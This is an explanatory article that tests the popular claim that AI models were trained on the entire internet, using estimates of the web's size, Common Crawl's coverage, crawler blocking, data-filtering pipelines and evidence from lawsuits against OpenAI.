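# The claim that AI models were trained on the entire internet

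## What is claimed, and what the words mean

The claim that AI models were trained on the entire internet is a popular account of how companies build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often add a second claim, that the same companies have now used up all the data there is. Journalists, consultants and technology executives have repeated one or both claims since at least 2023. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, a 2024 conference paper, the researcher Stefan Baack calls the idea of training on the whole internet a "false narrative".

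Elon Musk made the best-known statement of this kind on 8 January 2025, when his companies included the AI developer xAI. He was speaking in an interview livestreamed on X with Mark Penn, the head of the marketing company Stagwell. The business news site Nairametrics quoted Musk as saying "We've literally run out of the entire internet" and then adding all books and all interesting videos.

That quotation joins two parts of a sentence that Musk never joined, though it keeps the general meaning. In the machine transcript on the podcast site Listen Notes, the sentence breaks off halfway and starts again: "literally run out of you take the entire Internet and all books ever written". Musk then adds the interesting videos, remarking that nobody needs a thousand identical cat videos, and describes reducing all of this to tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Musk concludes that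 AI training has exhausted the sum of human knowledge, and that this happened "basically" the year before. A moment later, Musk says that AI "has run out of all human knowledge to train on".

Earlier examples come from more sober sources. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, cites two from 2023 as dubious. One is an explainer by the consulting firm McKinsey, which describes the cost of asking a model "to train using nearly the entire internet". McKinsey kept the sentence when it updated the page in April 2024. The sentence fits poorly with the lines that follow, which put the training text of OpenAI's model GPT-3 at 45 terabytes and compare that with a quarter of the Library of Congress. Elsewhere the page uses the phrase "a broad swath of the internet", which is a much safer claim.

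Baack's other example is an article by Sara Morrison for the news site Vox. A passage reproduced in EPIC's *Vox* (2023) describes the collection of training data with the words "if it's out there, it takes it". Morrison's complaint is that the collectors don't distinguish between copyrighted works, personal data and anything else, and it can be fair even if they miss most of what exists. In the same passage, Ben Winters of EPIC, a privacy group, speaks of scraping only the "top layer of the internet".

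People still make the claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) lists among "the facts" that developers built their models by "ingesting the totality of human information online". In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 made the claim in the headline *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), roughly "AI is eating up the internet, and we will soon have nothing left to feed it". A month later Koebler (2026), in *‘Doom Loop’*, quoted a prediction that millions of people will come to regard models "hoovering up" all their work as theft.

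Other writers are more careful and claim only that AI companies used a large part of the internet. Wright (2026), in *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work*, writes that the companies train on "a sizable chunk" of everything ever published online, and Scientific American's *Generative AI Models Are Sucking Up Data from All Over the Internet* says they collect "much of the searchable Internet". Evidence that models were not trained on the entire internet does not refute these claims.

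### Three claims in one

The saying runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Coverage: models have trained on all the text that is online.
- Exhaustion: no useful text is left that developers have not already used.
- Forecast scarcity: within some number of years, training will need more text than exists.

Coverage is a claim about a proportion. It is true if the text a model processed in training includes all, or all but a negligible amount, of the part of the internet the speaker has in mind, so one large class of missing pages makes it false. The size of the training set alone cannot show whether the claim is true, because an enormous collection may still be a small fraction of that part of the internet.

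Exhaustion is true if adding any of the remaining text would improve a model too little to be worth the trouble, and false if some developer could still get a better model by adding human-written text that it has not used. Musk's cat videos are an example of this claim, because someone who leaves out a thousand near-identical videos is no longer claiming coverage, only that the worthwhile material has been used up. Exhaustion could be true while coverage is false, if all the unused text were spam and copies. The reverse is also possible, because people keep writing, and a model that had covered everything last year would have new text to learn from this year.

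One company may have run out of text even if the industry has not. For legal or technical reasons, it may be unable to access a publisher's archive that a competitor has licensed.

Forecast scarcity is the claim that, by a stated date, developers will want more text for their largest training runs than exists. The forecast could fail because the stock of text is larger than the forecasters supposed, or because developers find ways to improve models without ever more text. Anyone who makes this forecast accepts that text remains today, so it doesn't support the claim of exhaustion and, if anything, counts against it.

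Press accounts move between the three claims without distinguishing them. PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) treats exhaustion as coverage, taking Musk's remark and talk of "peak data" by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever to mean that all available data on the internet has gone into training. Sherwood News' *Musk* uses coverage to explain the shortage, saying that the industry has "slurped up pretty much everything on the internet". Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, calls a forecast by the research institute Epoch AI only "slightly more conservative" than Musk's claim, but the forecast puts the end of the supply years ahead and Musk puts it in the past, so they cannot both be right about the same text. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes exhaustion, and a reader could accept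 its argument and still worry about scarcity later on.

### Which internet?

The internet is the network that connects computers, and the web is the linked pages that people reach through it. People who say "the entire internet" usually mean the web, or the part of it they can see. A claim about coverage depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn, and there are at least five places to draw it.

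The narrowest meaning is a single crawl, the pages that one program gathers in one sweep by visiting addresses and following links. The standard example comes from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit whose free archive is the starting point for most open training datasets. Baack puts each of its monthly crawls from 2017 to 2023 at three to five billion web addresses. A crawl usually holds a page's code and text but not its images.

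Common Crawl's crawls together cover more of the web than any single crawl. The archive goes back to 2008 and had passed 9.5 petabytes (9,500 terabytes) by mid-2023. About half the addresses in each crawl also appear in earlier ones, so the archive contains fewer distinct addresses than adding up the crawls would suggest. Baack found that people often describe the archive as a copy of the internet, which Common Crawl's staff deny.

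A broader meaning is the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, including pages from sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. This is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean, since few strangers will ever find a page that no search engine lists.

The deep web is everything online that search engines do not list, including pages behind logins, private messages and internal company documents. Hardly anyone who repeats the saying means to include private email, but the phrase "totality of human information online" does include it. Axios also mentions Facebook rants and Instagram pictures, many of which only a user's friends can see.

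The claim is broader still if it covers images and video. Musk's list included videos. A developer could in principle have used all public text while leaving most public video untouched. Most of the evidence about training sets concerns text, as does most of what follows.

None of these circles has an exact boundary. Common Crawl's director told Baack that "the web is practically infinite", and that defining comprehensiveness "is a task in itself". For example, a calendar page with a "next month" link can generate new addresses forever. A claim of complete coverage therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies a boundary.

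Training text can also come from outside all five circles. Developers have used large collections of books, some of which were never on an open web page. The essay *Models were trained by reading the internet* cites Chinchilla, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory whose training data drew on a collection of four million books. "The internet" therefore includes much that models did not train on and leaves out some of what they did.

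### Tokens, pretraining and epochs

The word "read" is also misleading, because training is more mechanical than reading. The same essay objects that the word leads people to think of models as learning, and then as knowing, and that this is a poor basis for judgements about policy or copyright.

A program first cuts text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model receives a run of tokens and predicts the next one. After "The kettle began to", it might give a high probability to "boil" and a low one to "vote". The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a very large body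 of text. Later phases, in which people rate the model's answers or write examples for it to imitate, use far less text, and the claim about the internet concerns pretraining.

If a developer collects twelve web pages of 800 words each, and two are copies of others, removing the copies (deduplication) leaves ten pages. At 0.8 words per token, each page contains 1,000 tokens, so the training corpus (the text prepared for training) contains 10,000 unique tokens.

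One full pass through those ten pages is an epoch. If the developer runs two epochs, the model processes 20,000 training tokens but only 10,000 tokens of different text. If the developer stops after half an epoch, or 5,000 tokens, and nothing is repeated, five of the ten pages are never used. The reported number of training tokens can therefore be larger or smaller than the corpus. Readers can't work out how many pages were on the web from either the training token count or the corpus size.

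### What counts as "trained on"

A model was trained on a page if the page's tokens went through the process just described. Four cases show how everyday speech differs from this definition.

If a crawler fetches a page but the developer's filter discards it, the model does not train on that page. Much crawled text is discarded this way. Baack explains that developers train on filtered samples of Common Crawl because the full archive contains too much that they do not want. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a separate program to recognise good text. According to *Models were trained by reading the internet*, its good examples included Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the forum site Reddit, and its bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. OpenAI started with about a trillion tokens of crawl text and used about 180 billion for training. A discarded page might have helped to train the filter,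 as a bad example, without ever reaching the language model.

A page can also pass every filter and be in the finished corpus but go unused in the training run, like the five unused pages in the toy example. People will say that it is "in the training data", and anyone who searches the dataset will find it, but the model learned nothing from it. This case is easy to miss because outsiders can sometimes inspect a dataset but can rarely see which parts of it a run used. Because some pages may go unused, the size of a corpus is only the maximum amount of distinct text that a model could have processed from it.

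In the third, harder case, a newspaper blocks crawlers, but a blogger copies two paragraphs from one of its articles. If the blog post is in the training data, the model trained on those two paragraphs but not on the article itself. If a chatbot later recites them correctly, that is good evidence that the words were somewhere in its training text, but rather weak evidence that the developer ever had the newspaper's page. People often quote, summarize and copy pages, so a model can output information from many pages it never processed.

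Finally, a chatbot may use live web search to look up a page while answering a question. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine, fetches some results and gives the model their text along with the user's question. The model uses that text to write its answer, but this isn't training, because the model's parameters don't change. The next conversation won't include the page's text unless the software fetches it again. A developer might later save such conversations and use them to train another model.

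An AI search tool can pick up a recent hoax without anyone retraining a model. In June 2026, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026), AI-generated results from the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely announced that President Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit forum had been posting invented stories about rabies and Vice President Vance to mislead AI systems. Dellinger blames the false answer partly on that campaign and partly on the AI's poor job of combining several sources.

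### Why the claim is easy to believe

A chatbot with live search can retrieve individual web pages on request without having been trained on them. To a user, though, search and training look much the same, because the chatbot discusses this morning's news or a small firm's opening hours in the same confident prose that it uses for the French Revolution. Unless the product shows its searches or the user notices the links, it is natural to infer that the model has already been trained on every page.

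Even with search switched off, a model can discuss a startling range of subjects. This is the better reason for believing the claim, but it is still weak evidence, because many facts appear on many web pages. If a training run includes a random 5% of pages, and fifty pages mention some fact, the chance that the run misses all fifty is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The run therefore has about a 92% chance of including that fact, compared with 5% for a fact that appears on only one page.

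These figures are only an illustration, because real filtering is not random and a model may not retain a fact that appears only once in its training data. But they show why casual testing is misleading. People tend to ask about things they have heard of, which are mostly things that many pages mention. The gaps are in material that appears once, in an obscure place, and few users would think to ask about it or be able to check the answer.

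## How much text the web holds

Testing the claim requires knowing how much text the web holds. Nobody has counted it, but Epoch AI has published estimates. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave the first ones, and the same team rewrote the paper in 2024 with different methods and much larger numbers. The new version had passed peer review for a conference that summer, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*.

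The 2024 version gives two kinds of estimate. The raw stock is all existing text of a given kind, before filtering. The effective stock is the part worth training on, multiplied to account for how often it can usefully be repeated in training. Citations of "300 trillion tokens" and "500 trillion tokens" often refer to different estimates from the same research.

### Counting the indexed web

Google does not publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from the number of search results, using a method published in 2016 by van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder. Suppose a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index contains about 250 billion pages.

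The team repeated this with 100 words, ranging from common to rare, using word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned dataset of web pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

The rest is arithmetic. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

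The last input, four bytes per token, is the most reliable. *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses the same figure for mostly English text. When Villalobos and colleagues ran several tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) on books, code, web pages and Chinese poetry, they always got between two and five characters per token.

The published median of 510 trillion comes from a simulation. The team gave each input a probability distribution, drew a random value from each, and repeated the calculation many times. The distributions were log-normal, which means that a value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. This kind of uncertainty does not by itself raise the answer, since the median of a product of independent log-normal quantities is the product of their medians. But the interval for the page count is lopsided. Its top is almost five times the median,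 while the median is only two and a half times its bottom. A log-normal curve fitted to those two ends has a higher median, near 350 billion pages, which would explain why the simulation gave a larger figure than the hand calculation.

The difference between 440 trillion and 510 trillion tokens hardly matters given the 95% interval, which spans a factor of sixteen, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

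Testimony in the government's antitrust case against Google offers a rough check. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records a lawyer asking Google's Pandurang Nayak whether the company's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak answered, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." At 7,000 bytes each, that many documents would hold 700 trillion tokens, which is well inside the interval. This is weak confirmation, because the lawyer supplied the number and Nayak only declined to dispute it.

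### Common Crawl, private text, pictures and video

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated four other raw stocks:

| Raw stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

Common Crawl's archive has about 75 billion distinct addresses. At 1,750 tokens per page, the same calculation gives about 131 trillion tokens, or about a quarter of the estimate for the indexed web.

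No search engine lists private posts and messages, so for the whole web the team started from the people who write them. They estimated how much text internet users produce in one reference year and scaled it up:

stock = text written in the reference year × (person-years of internet use so far ÷ person-years of use in the reference year)

The share of humanity that is online can be described by an S-shaped curve that starts near zero in 1950 and reaches half in 2016. Combined with population figures, that curve implies that everything people had written online by 2024 equals about twelve years of writing at the 2024 rate. This estimate assumes that the average user has always written the same amount and that nothing disappears, and both assumptions are doubtful.

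The team reached a similar total with a second method. They estimated the amount of text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. The estimate based on Facebook is 3,000 trillion tokens, and the one based on Reddit is 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion. Messaging apps add somewhat more than 1,000 trillion, and including a high estimate for the indexed web brings the total to about 3,000 trillion.

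The agreement is weaker than it looks, given that two of the platforms differ by a factor of twenty. The calculations also contain errors. The team converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about seven. They also compare 625 trillion tokens of unique email text with the stock on the platforms, although the email figure covers only a single year. Ten years of email at that rate would exceed the whole-web figure. The estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens is best read as "several times the indexed web".

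Pictures are hard to convert into an equivalent amount of text. One image may carry as little information as three tokens of text, but the programs that feed images to models often use hundreds of tokens for each. Villalobos and colleagues use the geometric mean, about 30 tokens per image. At that rate, a trillion new pictures a year for ten years come to 300 trillion tokens.

For video, they start from the 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute and scale up using YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. Their total of 1,350 trillion tokens fits a rate of 10 tokens per second of video, but they state a rate of 30, which would make the total about 4,000 trillion. Later in 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated only 400 trillion tokens for images and video combined, using 22 tokens per image or second of video and assuming that YouTube holds most online video.

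### From raw stock to effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on after deduplication. This is consistent with FineWeb, an open dataset drawn from Common Crawl, whose developers discarded about 85% of tokens, according to Epoch AI.

Repetition then makes the stock larger again. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text for several epochs without learning much less from it than from new text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, put the effect at a factor of two to five. With middling values for both adjustments, the calculation is:

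510 trillion × 20% worth using × 3 for repetition ≈ 300 trillion tokens

The published effective stock is also about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The lowest pair of adjustments (10% and a factor of two) gives 102 trillion and the highest (40% and a factor of five) gives 1,020 trillion, close to the ends of that interval.

In this example, only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct text. Because the effective stock counts repeats, it is comparable with the number of training tokens, which also includes them, but not with the size of a training corpus. The raw stock is the right comparison for the claim that models were trained on the entire internet.

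A figure caption in the revised paper gives the effective stock as about 400 trillion tokens. That estimate is for 2028, when the team's central projection has training runs using the whole stock. It is higher than the 300 trillion tokens given for 2024 because the team expects people to have written more by then. At the 7% yearly growth Epoch AI cites, the 2024 stock would reach 393 trillion tokens in 2028.

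Epoch AI has since restated the estimate with little change. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* divides the indexed web by five for quality and multiplies it by five for repetition, so the total stays at 500 trillion tokens. Its range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depends mostly on what is counted, with Common Crawl alone at the low end and private data included at the high end. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still puts the stock of public human text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens.

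### Why the 2022 estimate was so much smaller

In 2022 the same team had found only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Their estimate for language data of any quality ranged from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words. The top of that range came from the models they trusted least, one of which counted recorded speech.

The number was small because of how the team defined quality. In the training datasets developers were then building, they found that books, scientific papers and code made up 30% to 50%, and selected web pages made up most of the rest. They then estimated how large a dataset with that mix could get, counting 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words in digitized books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in papers, and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public code. The midpoints add up to about 4 trillion words. If that is 40% of the dataset, the whole dataset could hold about 10 trillion words, close to the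 team's published median of 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens).

Under this method, the supply of books, papers and code limits how much web text counts. Once the books run out, the recipe allows no more web pages, even if many good ones are left.

Two findings from 2023 overturned the earlier limit. Penedo and colleagues, who made RefinedWeb, showed that carefully filtered web text alone could produce better models than curated collections. That raised the estimate about fivefold, according to Villalobos and colleagues, and the second finding, about repetition, raised it by another factor of two to five. Multiplying 10 trillion by both gives 100 trillion to 250 trillion, which is below the new median of 300 trillion but within its interval.

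*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the first version of the forecast, had already listed "learned metrics to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources" among the ways the forecast could fail.

### How far off the figures could be

Google's index is a convenient stand-in for the web, but Google does not index every page that its crawler fetches. Nayak testified that Google wants a comprehensive index but that a bigger one is "not necessarily better, because you might fill it with junk". Some of the indexed content is repetitive, and according to Search Engine Land, Nayak said the web has a lot of duplication. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the index's size from result counts in Google's interface for programmers, which gives about twice as many results as the ordinary search page, so using the search page would have roughly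 halved their estimate.

A stranger problem is that the index does not seem to grow. Van den Bosch and colleagues followed its size for nine years and found it moving up and down around a stable average. Over roughly the same period the number of internet users, the number of Wikipedia pages and the amount of internet traffic all rose. Villalobos and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

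- Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Studies of broken links find that 2% to 16% stop working each year.
- Google may hold the index to a fixed size for reasons of cost, dropping the least useful pages as better ones arrive.
- The methods may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live.

Nayak's testimony lends some support to the second explanation. Nayak said the index had shrunk for a time, and that Google can keep it the same size and still improve it by removing junk. If Google caps the index, its size shows how many pages Google considers worth storing, and the public web could be much bigger.

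Because the evidence is mixed, the team assumes that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Even at 10%, it would grow to only 2.6 times its size in a decade, so an error in the growth rate matters much less than an error in the starting estimate.

The calculation also treats Common Crawl as a representative sample of the web, which Baack disputes. RefinedWeb comes from Common Crawl, so a skewed archive would distort the word frequencies and therefore the page count. Villalobos and colleagues tested the effect of a skew toward English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one research group puts the English share of web content at 20%. If that group is right, the index could be 2.25 times as large as estimated.

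Uncertainty about page length could instead lower the estimate. A sample of 1,000 RefinedWeb pages averaged about 640 tokens per page, compared with 1,750 in the main calculation. Much of the difference is probably due to cleaning, which removes menus, notices and other clutter. If these pages were typical, the indexed web would hold about 160 trillion tokens of prose, but pages that survive cleaning are not typical.

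None of these errors alone would change the estimate for the indexed web by a factor of ten, though two or three in the same direction might. A tight cap on Google's index could by itself make the estimate that much too low for the public web, if the public pages outside the index greatly outnumber those inside. It is unclear how much the missing pages would matter for training, since Google presumably judged many of them not worth listing.

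The estimate of the effective stock is less certain, because it also depends on how much text developers can use. It rose about thirtyfold between 2022 and 2024, although the web itself changed very little, and it could also fall. If only 3% of web text turned out to be worth training on, the same calculation would give about 45 trillion tokens.

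## How much of the web reaches a model

Most web pages drop out at one of three steps before a model can train on them. A crawler has to fetch the page, the developer's filters have to keep it, and the training run has to draw it from the corpus.

### What Common Crawl leaves out

Common Crawl does not fetch every page it knows about, so its software ranks them using harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a domain (a site's address, such as example.org) can be reached by following links from other domains. Each other domain adds to the score 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it. A domain with direct links from 10 others, and a shortest path of two links from 40 more, scores 10 + 40/2 = 30. According to Baack, domains with high scores are more likely to be included in a crawl, and with more of their pages.

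Each page gets its domain's score, so a good page on an obscure site ranks low. Common Crawl gives extra priority to new addresses and to those it hasn't visited for a while. Its database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and each crawl took three to five billion of them, or 12% to 20%. Even Wikipedia appears only in part. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would be worse, because it would include lower-ranked pages and more junk.

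The crawls contain few PDFs and miss pages that appear and vanish between visits. Facebook and other big social platforms have blocked Common Crawl for years.

Baack also reports that most of the content is English, partly because the crawler runs in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. "Most" may be a little strong, since *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of documents from nearly 100 crawls passed the FineWeb developers' test for English. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that a sample from a September 2025 crawl had much the same mix of languages as the million most visited websites, except that it had more German. But about half of those websites are in English, so the match is little evidence of how well the crawl covers languages whose speakers mostly use smaller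 sites.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

A site's owner can refuse a crawler by naming it in robots.txt, a text file that crawlers are supposed to check first. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from a million sites in September 2025. Of those sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, but only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

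Those figures count sites, and sites with a lot of text are more likely to refuse. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites Longpre and colleagues' 2024 audit of three training datasets. The audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

Reliable news outlets are especially likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Between the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. By contrast, the share of FineWeb that a scoring model classified as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

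Robots.txt cannot technically stop a crawler, but two 2025 studies that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Disallowing a crawler also doesn't remove text from earlier crawls. Over 20% of the tokens that FineWeb's educational subset took from pre-2024 crawls come from pages that their domains now bar Common Crawl from crawling. Some newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and disallow others.

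### From 1.2 trillion pages to a corpus

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, shows how much text was lost at each stage for a large commercial model. Microsoft AI added no synthetic data in pretraining, so its figures describe text written by people, apart from any machine-written pages that remained.

Microsoft's own crawler, which obeys robots.txt, supplied most of the web pages. A program then extracted the text from each page's code and identified its language. Ordinary extraction programs often garble equations and computer code, so Microsoft AI built a separate extractor for scientific pages.

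Content filters removed adult material, pirate sites, pages that broke company policy and pages that duplicated a separate PDF collection. Exact deduplication then removed copies. The software put each page into lower case, trimmed the spaces, computed a short code called a hash from the remaining text, and kept only one page for each hash.

Fuzzy deduplication catches near-copies, such as a press release that two sites print under different headlines. It estimates what proportion of the distinct short sequences of text in two pages appear in both. If each page has 100 distinct sequences and 90 appear in both, the pages have 110 distinct sequences between them, and their similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82. Microsoft AI set the threshold at 0.8, so its deduplication would remove one of these pages.

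| Stage | Pages left (billion) | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | 1,200 | – |
| Content filters | 794 | 34% |
| Exact deduplication | 423 | 47% |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 190 | 55% |

About 84% of the pages were removed before any program judged how useful the writing was, and most of those were copies. The two rounds of deduplication removed 76% of the pages that reached them. Microsoft's crawler isn't unusual in collecting so many copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that deduplication cut 38.7 billion documents from Common Crawl to 9.7 billion, a loss of 75%.

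Two further kinds of deduplication target pages that are repetitive but share little exact wording. A site may generate thousands of calculator pages that differ only in their numbers. To find these, Microsoft AI compared the most frequent tokens on each page, which reveal the common template. For semantic duplicates, the developers used a model to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then kept a few documents from each cluster of similar ones. This matters most for code, because thousands of students solve the same programming exercise in nearly the same way.

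To remove AI-written text, Microsoft AI scored pages with a detection model, inspected domains by hand and excluded domains with a lot of it. This method also discards any human writing on the excluded domains and can leave AI-written pages on others.

Quality filtering removed a much larger share of pages than any of these steps. The developers used models to score general English pages on qualities such as factual accuracy, writing quality and information density, then discarded the lowest 70%. Simpler rules about word statistics and punctuation removed more. Of the 73.4 billion English pages left after fuzzy deduplication, 4.6 billion, or about 6%, ended up in the general web collection. The true survival rate is somewhat higher, because pages about science and code, and important sites such as Wikipedia, went through separate pipelines.

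Microsoft AI also filtered Common Crawl, where about 300 billion captures came from only about 100 billion addresses. Filtering, deduplication and comparison with Microsoft's own crawl left 24.2 billion pages. Quality filtering then left 2.8 billion general English documents.

FineWeb is an earlier, open example. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes reducing 96 Common Crawl crawls to 15 trillion tokens through text extraction, basic filtering, fuzzy deduplication and two more sets of filters. Each crawl was deduplicated separately, so a page that Common Crawl fetched in several different months can appear in the dataset several times. FineWeb therefore contains less than 15 trillion tokens of distinct text.

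### What the training run used

Microsoft AI gives both the unique tokens in its corpus and the training tokens that the model processed during pretraining:

| Source | Share of run | Training tokens (trillion) | Unique tokens (trillion) | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
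| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | 30.0 | 29.2 | 1.03 |

The training run was nearly the same size as the corpus, but it repeated code and mathematics and left out much of the general web text. More than half of the run was code, and only 15% was general web text.

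The amount of distinct text in each row can't exceed either token count, so adding the smaller count from each row gives the most distinct text that the model can have processed in pretraining:

7.4 + 2.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.4 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 16.9 trillion tokens

Pretraining left out at least 12 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI had collected, cleaned and kept. A later phase of 3.55 trillion tokens drew on the same corpus. Even if every token in that phase had been new to the model, the total would be about 20 trillion.

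The 16.9 trillion tokens are about 3% of the indexed web, based on the median estimate of 510 trillion. Across the interval around that estimate, the share ranges from 0.8% to 13%. The model could have covered the indexed web only if the web held less than a seventh of the lowest figure in the interval.

However, much of the missing text is junk, and leaving it out makes little difference to the model. A fairer comparison is with the 10% to 40% of web text that Villalobos and colleagues thought worth using, which is 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens at the median estimate. On that basis, the share is between 8% and 33%.

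These percentages are too high, because the 16.9 trillion tokens include code, books and journals. Most of the code came from public GitHub repositories, and 4.5 trillion tokens of it were commits, which record individual changes to a program. A count of ordinary web pages probably misses most of this code. Without the code, books and journals, about 9 trillion tokens remain, which is less than 2% of the median estimate and 4% to 17% of the part worth using.

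Microsoft's crawl also casts doubt on the estimate of the web's total size, because its 1.2 trillion pages are nearly five times the median estimate for Google's index. At the average page length that Villalobos and colleagues used, those pages would hold 2,100 trillion tokens, which is the top of their interval. The 190 billion pages left after fuzzy deduplication would hold about 330 trillion. The median therefore looks reasonable for distinct text, but is probably too low for everything a crawler can fetch. If 330 trillion is the right total, the model's share is about 5%.

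The share of non-English text fell most at the final stage, when Microsoft AI chose what to train on. That choice favored English far more than the company's crawler did. Languages other than English made up 61% of the pages left after fuzzy deduplication, but only about one token in sixteen in the training run came from the general multilingual collection. Other categories, such as science and PDFs, also included some non-English text.

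### Other disclosed sizes

*The FineWeb Datasets* compares FineWeb with other open collections. It lists Google's C4 at 172 billion tokens, the public part of RefinedWeb at 500 billion, and the deduplicated version of RedPajama2 at 20 trillion. Those 20 trillion tokens would be about 4% of the median estimate for the indexed web, even if every token were distinct.

A model described as trained on a dataset may have processed only a small fraction of it. To compare FineWeb with other datasets, its developers trained models on a random 350 billion tokens from each. For FineWeb, that was just over 2% of the dataset.

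Leading commercial developers usually disclose less. Baack notes that OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4's pretraining data, and Meta about Llama 2's, for competitive reasons. Microsoft AI gives token counts but not the full list of its datasets or suppliers. Without token counts, outsiders can't calculate what share of the web a model was trained on. Still, a secret corpus would need about thirty times as much distinct text as Microsoft AI's run to match the median estimate. Google could come closest because it has the index, but it would have to train on a vast amount of text that other developers discard.

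The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the main web domains they scraped, but they can report the amount of text as a broad range. The top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so corpora of 15 trillion and 500 trillion tokens would be reported the same way.

### What the OpenAI lawsuits show

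Lawsuits by authors and newspapers have produced more detail about OpenAI's training data. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, describes collecting "a broad and diverse swath of text from many sources on the Internet". OpenAI used a filtered version of Common Crawl and built new datasets from other websites. The public description gives no total, but it describes a selection of text from the web rather than all of it.

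A lawsuit by news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft offers a rare estimate of how much published material reaches a model. The suit covers more than 10.8 million articles. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI says the publishers' experts contend that only 6.3 million, or about 58%, were used in training. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, and the experts may have missed some articles that were used, though the publishers had good reason to find as many as they could. Age may explain part of the gap, since two-thirds of the *New York Times* articles in the case appeared before 1981.

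### Text from beyond the open web

A training corpus also contains text that is not freely available on the web. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, licensed only for non-commercial use. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on this collection.

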